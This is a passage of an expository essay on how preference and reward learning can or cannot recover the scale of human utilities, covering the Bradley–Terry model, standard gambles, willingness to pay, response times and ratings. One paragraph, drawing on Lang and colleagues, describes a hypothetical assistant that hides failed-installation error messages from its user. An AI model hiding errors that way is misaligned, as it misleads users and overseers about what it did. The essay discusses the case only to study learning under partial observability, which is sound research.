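Someone who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. If she walks to work every day, walking may be slightly better for her than taking the bus, or much better.

In the second row, the person takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with β times its value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a 2025 paper on estimating rewards from such behaviour, explains why shaping goes undetected. Her choices in a state depend only on the differences in value between the actions available there, so adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't affect what she chooses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity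 remains however rich the data are.

A fragment is a stretch of any length from a course of events. Comparing a single transition with an empty fragment shows how far that transition's reward is from 0, so Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments determine the reward exactly. Comparisons of whole courses of events from the start determine only the return, up to a constant. Choices between gambles determine the return up to a positive affine transformation, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies.

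The result for fragments depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider comparisons of fragments with equal length, where adding a constant to every reward does not affect the choices. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to every reward gives it 1 point per step, and its best policy is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Unlike a constant added to a whole utility function, which does no harm, a constant added to every step can reverse the task if the robot's actions affect how long the task lasts.

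### A safe action and a risky one

Noiseless comparisons do worst in the table's last column, and an example from Knox and colleagues shows why. A safe action always yields 0. A risky action is equally likely to win or lose, and a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so it is better than the safe one. If a win is worth 9, its expected reward is −0.5, so the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, so no number of these comparisons can reveal which action she would want.

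Mistakes can supply the missing information. Suppose she follows the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 0.1. She then chooses the safe outcome over the loss 73 percent of the time. She chooses the win over the safe outcome 75 percent of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71 percent if it is worth 9. So if she chooses the win over the safe outcome more often than the safe outcome over the loss, the risky action is better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* why this works in general. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so the probabilities determine all the differences. Noiseless comparisons show only the sign of each difference.

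This advantage depends on the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the size of a difference. If she made a mistake 10 percent of the time regardless of the stakes, her mistakes would carry no information about the win's value. The advantage also depends on having unlimited data. At a β of 1, she would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 choices if the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. A real data set would rarely be large enough to distinguish these rates.

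Knox and colleagues propose another solution, which is to assume that people judge decisions instead of outcomes. In their model, people prefer the fragment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions come closer to the best available ones. Someone who judges this way prefers the risky action if the win is worth 11, even when she sees it end in a loss. Knox and colleagues proved that such judgments identify the best policies even without noise. In a delivery game, their model also predicted the preferences of paid online workers better than the usual model based on total reward. Without noise, however, judgments of regret still don't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles every regret.

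### The confound between noise and scale

Noisy choices fix the scale only if β is known, as the table notes. Suppose a user chooses A over B 88 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this fits a utility gap of 2 with a β of 1, a gap of 1 with a β of 2, and a gap of 20 with a β of 0.1 equally well. The choice probability depends only on β × (u(A) − u(B)), so multiplying every utility by c and dividing β by c leaves every prediction unchanged. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the same for choices among any number of options.

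*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the effect in terms of temperature, the inverse of β. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap, so someone who labeled a pair correctly 90 percent of the time would now do so 75 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes the wrong temperature therefore gets rewards of the wrong size, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) warns. If the true temperature is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the estimated rewards are half as large as the true ones.

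A constraint on the utilities can separate the two quantities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. *The Missing Coefficients* instead requires a user's weights on the different qualities of an output to be non-negative and add up to one. If her choices show that the weights divided by the temperature are 3 and 1, the temperature is 1/4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Finding both weights also requires comparisons in which the two qualities vary separately. Such constraints give each user a definite noise level, but its unit depends on the constraint, and a different constraint would fit the choices equally well.

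In the safe-or-risky example, the assistant didn't need to know β. It only had to see whether the user was more reliable about the win than about the loss, assuming β was the same for both comparisons. Noisy choices determine the ratios between utility gaps, and those ratios are enough to find the best action for one person with one set of preferences.

The user's choices do not provide enough information to combine candidates. In the example with plans A, B and C, the factor k that multiplied candidate 2 could be 1 or 5. Candidate 2 predicts that the user will choose plan B over plan C 82 percent of the time, whether k is 5 and β is 1 or k is 1 and β is 5. Yet the assistant picks plan C when k is 1 and plan B when k is 5. To choose between the plans, it would have to know β, which is itself measured per unit of utility. Setting β to 1 for every candidate defines one unit of utility as the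 amount that shifts the log-odds of a choice by 1.

### Two kinds of harm

So the data can fall short in two ways. First, ordinal data may not determine the best action even when only one candidate remains, because it cannot distinguish a win worth 9 from a win worth 11, and these values imply different preferences over gambles. Second, an unknown scale causes problems only when the system averages over several candidates, as with plans A, B and C.

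Much of the literature deals with one reward function at a time, so it can treat scale as harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call rescaling unproblematic because it doesn't change the preference ordering, which is right for a single reward function. For example, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system for Google Maps that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of its routes by 16 to 24 percent. Multiplying every route's score by ten would not change which route ranks first.

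A system can run into the second problem even if its designers don't treat it as one. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present *UBP2*, a method for planning a robot's actions. They accept that comparisons don't reveal the scale of the true reward, and aim only to learn a function that yields the same comparisons. But their planner averages the predictions of several reward models. They train all the models on the Bradley–Terry formula without a temperature, which amounts to setting β to 1 and gives the models a common unit by convention.

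### When attention varies or the person sees too little

The ratios between gaps are also uncertain if β changes from one comparison to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the reward gap multiplied by attention. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing proves that comparisons alone generally cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies.

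Differences in attention between pairs can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. Attention is 0.1 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C, and 0.05 for A against C. The log-odds in favour of the better option are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so a majority is right about every pair. But no single set of scores fits all three, because scores that fit the first two pairs would put A ahead of C by 0.6 instead of 0.1. With equal numbers of comparisons, the closest Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, which puts B first. Xing's example of a reversal has the same pattern. If attention were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the scores.

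Attention also differs between people. In a study of perceptual judgments that Xing analysed, the sensitivity of choices to the size of a difference varied sixfold across evaluators. If the same were true of preferences, a choice rate of 88 percent could mean a gap of 2 for one person and a gap of one third for another.

A comparison can determine the scale if something in it already has a known size. In the model of *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), each comparison score is a reward gap minus a margin, divided by an unknown scale q. Add the score for A against B to the score for B against C, then subtract the score for A against C. The reward gaps cancel, leaving only the margins divided by q. If every margin is 1, the result is −1/q, so a result of −0.5 means that q is 2. The method fails if the margins also cancel, or if q differs between the three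 comparisons. The margins supply the unit, so someone has to set them in advance. Sums of money can also supply a unit, as can anchor labels, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses to identify both the mean and the spread of a reward.

People may also judge events that they only partly see. Lang and colleagues consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error message doesn't know whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. If she considers these equally likely, her comparisons reveal only the average of their returns, so returns of 0 and −4 fit as well as −1 and −3. Even a learner given her exact beliefs may be unable to recover the returns. In some cases no ambiguity remains, but Lang and colleagues show that in others it can be large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies.

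### Using a reward function somewhere new

One reason to learn preferences instead of copying behaviour is to predict or choose well under new conditions. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data offer little evidence about what lower taxes would do. Economists estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax, then simulated their behaviour under other rates.

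The table's last column assumes that learning and use take place in the same environment, so it doesn't guarantee that this will work. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another. Given any true reward function and any target number for each state and action, some redistribution of the true rewards leaves all behaviour in the first environment unchanged. In the second environment, that same redistribution makes the expected reward of every action whose transition probabilities have changed equal to its target.

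In the redistribution example, an action led to two states with equal probability, and learned rewards of 104 and −96 had the same average as the true rewards of 4 and 4. Suppose the probabilities in the new environment are 60 and 40 percent. The true expected reward is still 4, but the learned one is 0.6 × 104 − 0.4 × 96 = 24. If the learned rewards were swapped, it would be −16. Larger rewards could produce any expected value, even though the learned function fitted the original behaviour perfectly.

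The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If a designer can assume that they depend only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. Shaping can still mislead, because a term that cancels under one set of transition probabilities need not cancel under another. More varied data help. According to Rawat and Rust, noisy behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner can create some of this variety itself, because its actions change the environment that another agent faces. The paper's goal is also weaker than recovering the exact reward function.

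Observing optimal behaviour in more environments cannot reveal the scale, however, because doubling a reward function leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Behaviour in new environments also depends on what the person believes about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's model of the world, too, is only partly identifiable from its behaviour.

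### Separating preferences from irrationality

The confound between noise and scale extends to the sign of the utility function, which is a more serious problem. Multiplying a utility function by c and dividing β by c leaves the predictions unchanged, even when c is −1. The model then describes someone who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and reliably chooses what she likes least. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) finds this ambiguity in learning from several experts of unknown reliability. The experts' comparisons fit the reward function that reliable experts share, but they fit its negative equally well if every reliable expert is treated as an adversary. Which version the method learns depends on its starting point and on whether most experts are reliable.

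Armstrong and Mindermann take the problem to its limit. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, with all its biases. A learner that knows everything she would do in every situation still has to divide this behaviour into the two parts. Any reward function at all is compatible with it, because some planner turns that function into exactly this behaviour. Three extreme explanations always fit:

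- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a reasonable programming language, all three explanations are close to the simplest possible, because a program can build each one from the behaviour with a few extra lines. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another that is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the extreme ones, since it has to specify every bias in detail. One such detail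 is that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Critics object that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it works well, because one could also describe the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event. They add that a sensible explanation of human behaviour may be complex but still be the simplest one there is, if human behaviour is that complicated. These objections weaken the conjecture, but they don't address the reversed explanation, which simplicity cannot exclude even if the conjecture is false. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use any description that gives the right ones, whereas a value learner has to act on the part labelled "reward".

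Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation. Some can be very weak. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance is enough to exclude the reversed explanation. But the learner needs a more specific assumption to decide whether someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number is showing a bias or acting on a preference.

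*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes the moderately strong assumption that people plan almost optimally. The method starts with a near-optimal planner and adjusts it using the data. The results suggest that this might work, but they come from simple simulations, not real people.

Knowing the bias doesn't always solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Joining a gym is worth −1 to her, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising and its benefits at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of people with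 such time-inconsistent discounting doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the actions of such a person. In one model, the observer knows only that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by guessing that her latest action is the best one, but no method can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards. In the other model, her choices follow the exponential rule with a fixed β, and her estimates of the rewards approach the true values. The observer can then recover the sizes by counting how often she takes each action, but has to know β, because her behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. When every choice is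 among the same actions, her behaviour also leaves open a constant added to all of the rewards, so the observer has to know their sum as well.

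## Measuring how strongly people prefer things

A learner that only watches choices has to infer how strong a preference is from a person's mistakes, and this fails if the mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern. Designers can instead collect cardinal information more directly by offering people gambles, asking what they would pay, timing their decisions, or having them rate outcomes.

### Standard gambles

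The earlier question about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam was a standard gamble. The traveller compared the middle outcome for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome at which the traveller was indifferent between the two options became the utility of the middle outcome, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a version with money. Its 15 participants stated what chance of winning €5,000, and otherwise nothing, would be as good to them as getting a smaller sum, such as €30, for certain.

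People find it hard to name an exact point of indifference, so Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, ask yes-or-no questions that narrow it down. Suppose an assistant is estimating how much a patient values life with chronic back pain, on a scale where immediate death is 0 and full health is 1. It asks whether she would accept a treatment that cures her with probability p and otherwise kills her. She refuses when p is 0.5, accepts at 0.9, refuses at 0.7 and accepts at 0.8, so her utility for life with back pain is between 0.7 and 0.8. At the midpoint, 0.75, the difference in utility between death and life with back pain is three times the difference between life with back pain and full health.

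People struggle to weigh more than five or six features of an outcome at once, so Braziunas and Boutilier ask about a few features at a time while holding the others fixed. This gives each group of features its own scale from 0 to 1. They then ask about a few complete outcomes to find out how much each group counts. For example, someone choosing a flat can say how she would trade a better kitchen against a shorter commute, and her answers put the two on a common scale.

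An extreme worst outcome can make the gambles uninformative. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people in the UK to choose between life situations, both for themselves and as policymakers. They gradually lowered the chance of the worse result from one in two to one in a million. As policymakers, some participants refused every gamble that involved death. The value of being alive was then so large that it hid all differences between the ways of living, and the researchers had to estimate those differences again without the lethal gambles. This was possible because most of the gambles involved only neighbouring situations, such as a choice between a guaranteed middling life and a gamble on a slightly better or slightly worse one.

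Standard gambles also assume that people maximize expected utility. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, describes how people depart from this assumption. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If the patient's reference point is her present life with back pain, she sees the treatment as risking a loss. She will demand a high chance of a cure before accepting it, and her answer will overstate how much she values life with back pain.

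Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, correct for this with the formula

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

Here λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights the person gives to the probabilities of a gain and a loss. If the patient uses the stated probabilities unchanged but counts losses double, her answer of 0.75 becomes 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) lists Tversky and Kahneman's standard estimates, including λ = 2.25. Their probability-weighting curves give a 75 percent chance of a gain a weight of 0.568 and a 25 percent chance of a loss a weight of 0.294. Her utility then falls to 0.46, so the step from death to back pain is slightly smaller than the step from back pain to full health, instead of three times as large.

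Lipman and colleagues measured these quantities separately for each of 97 students, who imagined being 50 years old with 20 years left in impaired health. The median λ was 2. For the mildest of three health states, the correction lowered the average utility from 0.75 to 0.51. A second method, the time trade-off, asks how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years in the impaired state. It gave 0.67 before correction and 0.49 after. The two methods roughly agreed only after correction, which suggests that the correction removes a real distortion.

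But the agreement depended on using the measured weights directly. When Lipman and colleagues instead fitted standard curves to each student's answers, a gap of 0.10 remained. λ also varied widely among the students, from 1 to 3.5 for the middle half. Ignoring probability weights, an answer of 0.75 means a utility of 0.75 when λ is 1 and 0.46 when λ is 3.5, so a single correction for everyone would be wrong for many of them. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) adds that people appear to misweight probabilities much less when they choose between two options than when they state a value, and predicts that some question formats would reverse the pattern of misweighting. A correction estimated with one kind of question may therefore not suit another.

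Researchers also disagree about whether a designer should correct the answers at all. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether loss aversion is a mistake, and that it is bold to claim to know people's preferences better than they report them. If the patient really does care more about losing what she has, a correction removes part of what she wants. The designer can't tell from her answers whether her loss aversion is a mistake, because that depends on one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs.

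### Willingness to pay

Asking people what they would pay for an improvement measures how strongly they want it without using gambles. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applies this approach to training language models, where improving responses to one prompt often makes responses to another worse. The paper proves that no method can always find the model a developer would prefer if its only data is which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

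The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their comparisons are identical. Any method that uses only these comparisons will therefore pick the same model for both, and one developer will get the model they like less.

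In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable.

The theorem leaves open whether noisy comparisons could help, since under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose one option over another reveals how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency can reflect how easily people notice a difference rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and correct health information over dangerously wrong advice. Because people make few mistakes about either choice, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same size. Most datasets also contain only one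 comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to observe.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore had five labelers, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers, state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. This produced more than 25,000 judgments and took the labelers roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons. They then fitted a reward function r by minimizing the sum of

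(r(better) − r(worse) − amount)²

over all the judgments. If one improvement is worth $5 and another $1, the fitted gaps should be in the ratio of five to one.

The model trained on amounts had a squared error 56 percent lower on held-out judgments than one trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the amounts contain more than noise. The result is weaker evidence that the amounts measure importance correctly, because Whitfill and Slocum graded both models on stated amounts, and only the first model had been trained on such amounts.

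Another of their experiments is more convincing. Labelers judged two models that differed on just three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. Whitfill and Slocum compared their method with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method favoured the model that the labeler preferred as a whole in 90 percent of 401 cases, against 83 percent for direct preference optimization. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, in which theirs was right 92 percent of the time and the other 33 percent. (Both count as right when the labeler was indifferent.)

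The gains were smaller and less consistent when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full chatbot on the amounts. It favoured the better response 51.6 percent of the time, about as often as the chatbot trained on comparisons, at 51.1 percent. Weighting each case by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 percent. It did worse on matters of style, at 55.6 percent against 66.7, as one would expect if training had shifted effort towards the more important cases. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's responses with those of GPT-4, it won 5.9 percent of the time against 3.8.

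The method assumes that the fiftieth dollar is worth as much as the first. Suppose a labeler has $100 and her utility is the logarithm of the money she has left. Paying $10 lowers her utility by ln(100/90) = 0.105, and paying $50 lowers it by ln(100/50) = 0.693. An improvement she would pay $50 for is therefore worth 6.6 times as much to her as one she would pay $10 for, but the method counts it as worth only five times as much. This distortion is small for small sums but grows for the serious errors that the method is meant to catch.

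The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments usually didn't differ much, but that research concerned other goods. On a small shared test set, the labelers agreed only about 67 percent of the time. To combine the labelers' answers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences due to wealth, but also any real differences in how much the labelers care.

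### Coarse quality labels

A fixed standard of quality can also supply a unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* treats the utility of a response as a normally distributed quantity with mean r and standard deviation s, where a large s means that people disagree about the response. The probability that someone prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

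where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The confound between noise and scale returns here in another form. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number c multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by c, so no number of comparisons can reveal c.

Two thresholds remove this freedom. Suppose a response counts as acceptable if its utility is at least τ₁, and as good if it is at least τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it passes each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

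s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

The thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" can be set at 0 and 1. If 84 percent of people find a response acceptable and 50 percent find it good, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean r is 1 and the spread s is 1. If 69 percent find another response acceptable and 50 percent find it good, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so r is still 1 but s is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

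The gap between the thresholds is the unit of measurement. If we had put them at 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, every r and s would have been ten times as large, and the labels would have fit equally well.

In the experiments, the labels came from other AI models because existing datasets rarely include such grades. The researchers scored each response with either the external reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They subtracted the average score and set the thresholds at chosen quantiles of the results, so that a fixed share of responses fell below the lower threshold and the same share above the upper one. A "good" response was therefore one that another model ranked high among the responses in the dataset.

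The labels improved predictions on a benchmark called RewardBench. Among reward models trained on one dataset of human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry version chose the better response 71.7 percent of the time, a version with means and standard deviations but no thresholds did so 73.2 percent of the time, and the versions with thresholds did so 78.4 to 82.1 percent of the time. But on a second benchmark, one of the threshold versions scored 58.2 percent, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3 percent.

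A fixed scale can't explain these gains by itself, because multiplying every r and s by c changes none of the predicted choices. The gains most likely come from the information about quality that the external models added. The experiments therefore show that extra labels are useful, but they don't test whether the labels recover the scale of anyone's preferences. Testing that would require people to do the grading and to mean the same thing by "acceptable".

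### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* explains that this is useful because a person who finds option A twice as valuable as B and one who finds it ten times as valuable will both choose A, but the second will probably choose sooner. Recording the time takes almost no effort.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers, at +a and −a. A more cautious person has a higher a. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap r. The probability of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the average decision time is a × tanh(ar) / r. If we score each choice as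 +1 for the better option and −1 for the other, the average score is tanh(ar). Dividing this score by the average time gives r/a.

In the table, a is 1. The last column gives the gap an analyst would infer if they mistakenly counted one unit of reading time as part of each decision.

| True reward gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time | Gap inferred with reading time included |
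|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 | 0.86 |

The person makes about one mistake in 400 choices when the gap is 3 and one in 160,000 when it is 6, so distinguishing the two gaps by choices alone would take a very large sample. But the decision times differ by a factor of two. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak.

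The calculation yields r/a, which is the strength of preference (r) measured in units of the barrier (a). A person who is twice as cautious therefore appears to have preferences half as strong. An analyst could separate r from a by also using the choice frequencies, which depend on a × r. The result would be in units of the noise in the person's thinking, which the model sets to 1.

Reading time is a more practical problem. In the table, it shrinks the ratio between the two larger gaps from 2 to about 1.15. Sawarni and colleagues design their method to tolerate small errors in the assumed reading time, but they note that reading time may depend on the text in language tasks. They also generated all the response times in their experiments from the model, including those for a real collection of images, so the experiments don't show how well the model fits people.

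*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to measure preference strength, assuming only that, for the same annotator, faster choices reflect stronger preferences. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains a reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. But on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, real response times brought no benefit. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times.

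The same experiment tried two other signals of strength. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the annotators' own ratings of each preference as "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could have been chance. Agreement was the best of the signals, but the objection about spelling errors applies to it, because four annotators will agree about an obvious typo as readily as about dangerous medical advice.

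### Ratings

The simplest way to measure the strength of a preference is to ask for a number, such as a score from 0 to 10. These numbers can serve as utilities only if each step is worth the same. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it is, because a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

Cooper and colleagues checked ratings against standard gambles. Their participants rated five imaginary lives for satisfaction, and the median scores were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If equal steps in rating were equal steps in utility, a participant offered a 6 for certain should accept a gamble between an 8 and a 4 whenever the chance of the 4 was below one half. The typical participant refused at one half and accepted at one fifth. Cooper and colleagues estimated that participants would be indifferent when the chance of the 4 was about 0.32, which makes the loss in utility from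 6 to 4 a little over twice the gain from 6 to 8 (0.68 / 0.32). The true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4, because they tested no chances between one half and one fifth.

All along the scale, the typical answer was that a two-point rise is worth 2.2 times as much as the next one. For someone who gave that answer every time, going from 2 to 4 would be worth 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2, or almost 11, times as much as going from 8 to 10. A system that averaged her ratings would seriously undervalue help for people who are badly off.

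This conclusion depends on how one treats loss aversion, and the gambles are consistent with both of the following interpretations. If loss aversion is part of her preferences, the ratings are badly uneven. If losses count double simply because they are losses, as they did for the median student in the study by Lipman and colleagues, most of the factor of 2.2 disappears and the steps are nearly equal.

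Ratings are also hard to compare between people, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. Cooper and colleagues had everyone rate the same imaginary lives, which shows how each person uses the scale. But they still had to put people's utilities on a common scale by convention before averaging them.

### From one candidate to several

All these methods aim to measure the ratios between utility differences within one candidate utility function. A system that averages over several candidates also needs a unit of utility to be worth the same under each.

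| Method | Unit | What would have to be equal under every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The gap between the best and worst outcomes | The size of that gap |
| Willingness to pay | One dollar | The value of a dollar |
| Quality labels | The gap between two thresholds | The distance from "acceptable" to "good" |
| Response time | The decision barrier | How cautiously the person decides |
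| Rating | One step on the scale | The value of a step |

Measurement still helps rule out candidates. If two candidates predict different prices for the same improvement, the user's answer will count against one. The difficulty arises when the assistant has to act while several candidates remain.

In the example of the assistant choosing between plans A, B and C, suppose the user would pay up to $10 to get A instead of B if candidate 1 is right, and up to $50 to get B instead of A if candidate 2 is right. Measured in dollars, the gap between A and B is five times as large under candidate 2, so k is 5 and the assistant chooses B. But if a dollar is worth only a fifth as much to her under candidate 2, k is 1 and the assistant should choose C.

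Assuming that a dollar has equal value under both candidates is natural if they differ only in how they value the plans, and not in how they value anything else she could do with her money. The assumption is much less natural if candidate 2 describes someone who has lost interest in possessions, since she might offer $50 because money means little to her. Even in the first case, her payments can't show whether the assumption is correct, because multiplying all of candidate 2's utilities by the same number, including its utility for money, leaves every price she would pay unchanged.

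## Setting a common scale by convention

A designer who can't measure the relative scale of two candidate utility functions can still set it by a rule. Some rules fix the utility of particular outcomes or sums of money, while others give every candidate the same spread of utilities over the available options. Philosophers and economists dispute whether a true common scale exists, and the answer determines what such a rule has to achieve.

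### Is there a true common scale?

One argument for a true scale is that all the candidates describe the same person. In the example with plans A, B and C, the user will feel some definite amount of pleasure or disappointment, whichever plan the assistant picks. If missing plan B would devastate her under candidate 2, while missing plan A would barely bother her under candidate 1, then k, the multiplier on candidate 2, is large. On this argument, k has a true value even though the assistant may not know it.

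Economists have looked for such a unit to compare different people. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) review several attempts in *Fair Utilitarianism*. In 1881, Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest difference a person can notice as equally valuable to everyone. Setting β to 1 for every candidate in the Bradley–Terry model does something similar, since it measures utility by how reliably the user tells two options apart. Other economists use happiness surveys. Harsanyi imagined people comparing one person's circumstances and tastes with another's, without knowing which of the two they would be. By analogy, a user could try to compare having candidate 1's tastes and getting plan A with having candidate 2's tastes and getting plan B. Harsanyi assumed that everyone would make these comparisons the same way, which critics have disputed.

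Others hold that strength of preference can't be meaningfully compared across candidate utility functions. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, discusses the same dispute about moral theories. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. Suppose we could quadruple the population by halving average wellbeing. Average utilitarianism forbids this and total utilitarianism requires it, but neither theory provides a way to judge whether wrongly doing it would be worse than wrongly refusing. Several philosophers conclude that such comparisons are never possible, and John Broome thinks they rarely are.

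The candidates in value learning are usually more alike than these two theories. If utility measures feeling, the user's feelings are also evidence about k. But as Fleurbaey and Zuber note, Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do not automatically measure wellbeing, so a designer needs a separate argument to connect utility with wellbeing.

A designer can set the scale by convention whether or not a true scale exists. She might believe that the convention captures the true scale. She might know that it doesn't, but use it anyway so that an improbable candidate utility function with enormous stakes doesn't determine all the system's choices. Or she might deny that a true scale exists, and use the convention because the system has to act. The objection that a convention gets the scale wrong applies only to a designer who claims to have found the true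 one.

### Reference outcomes

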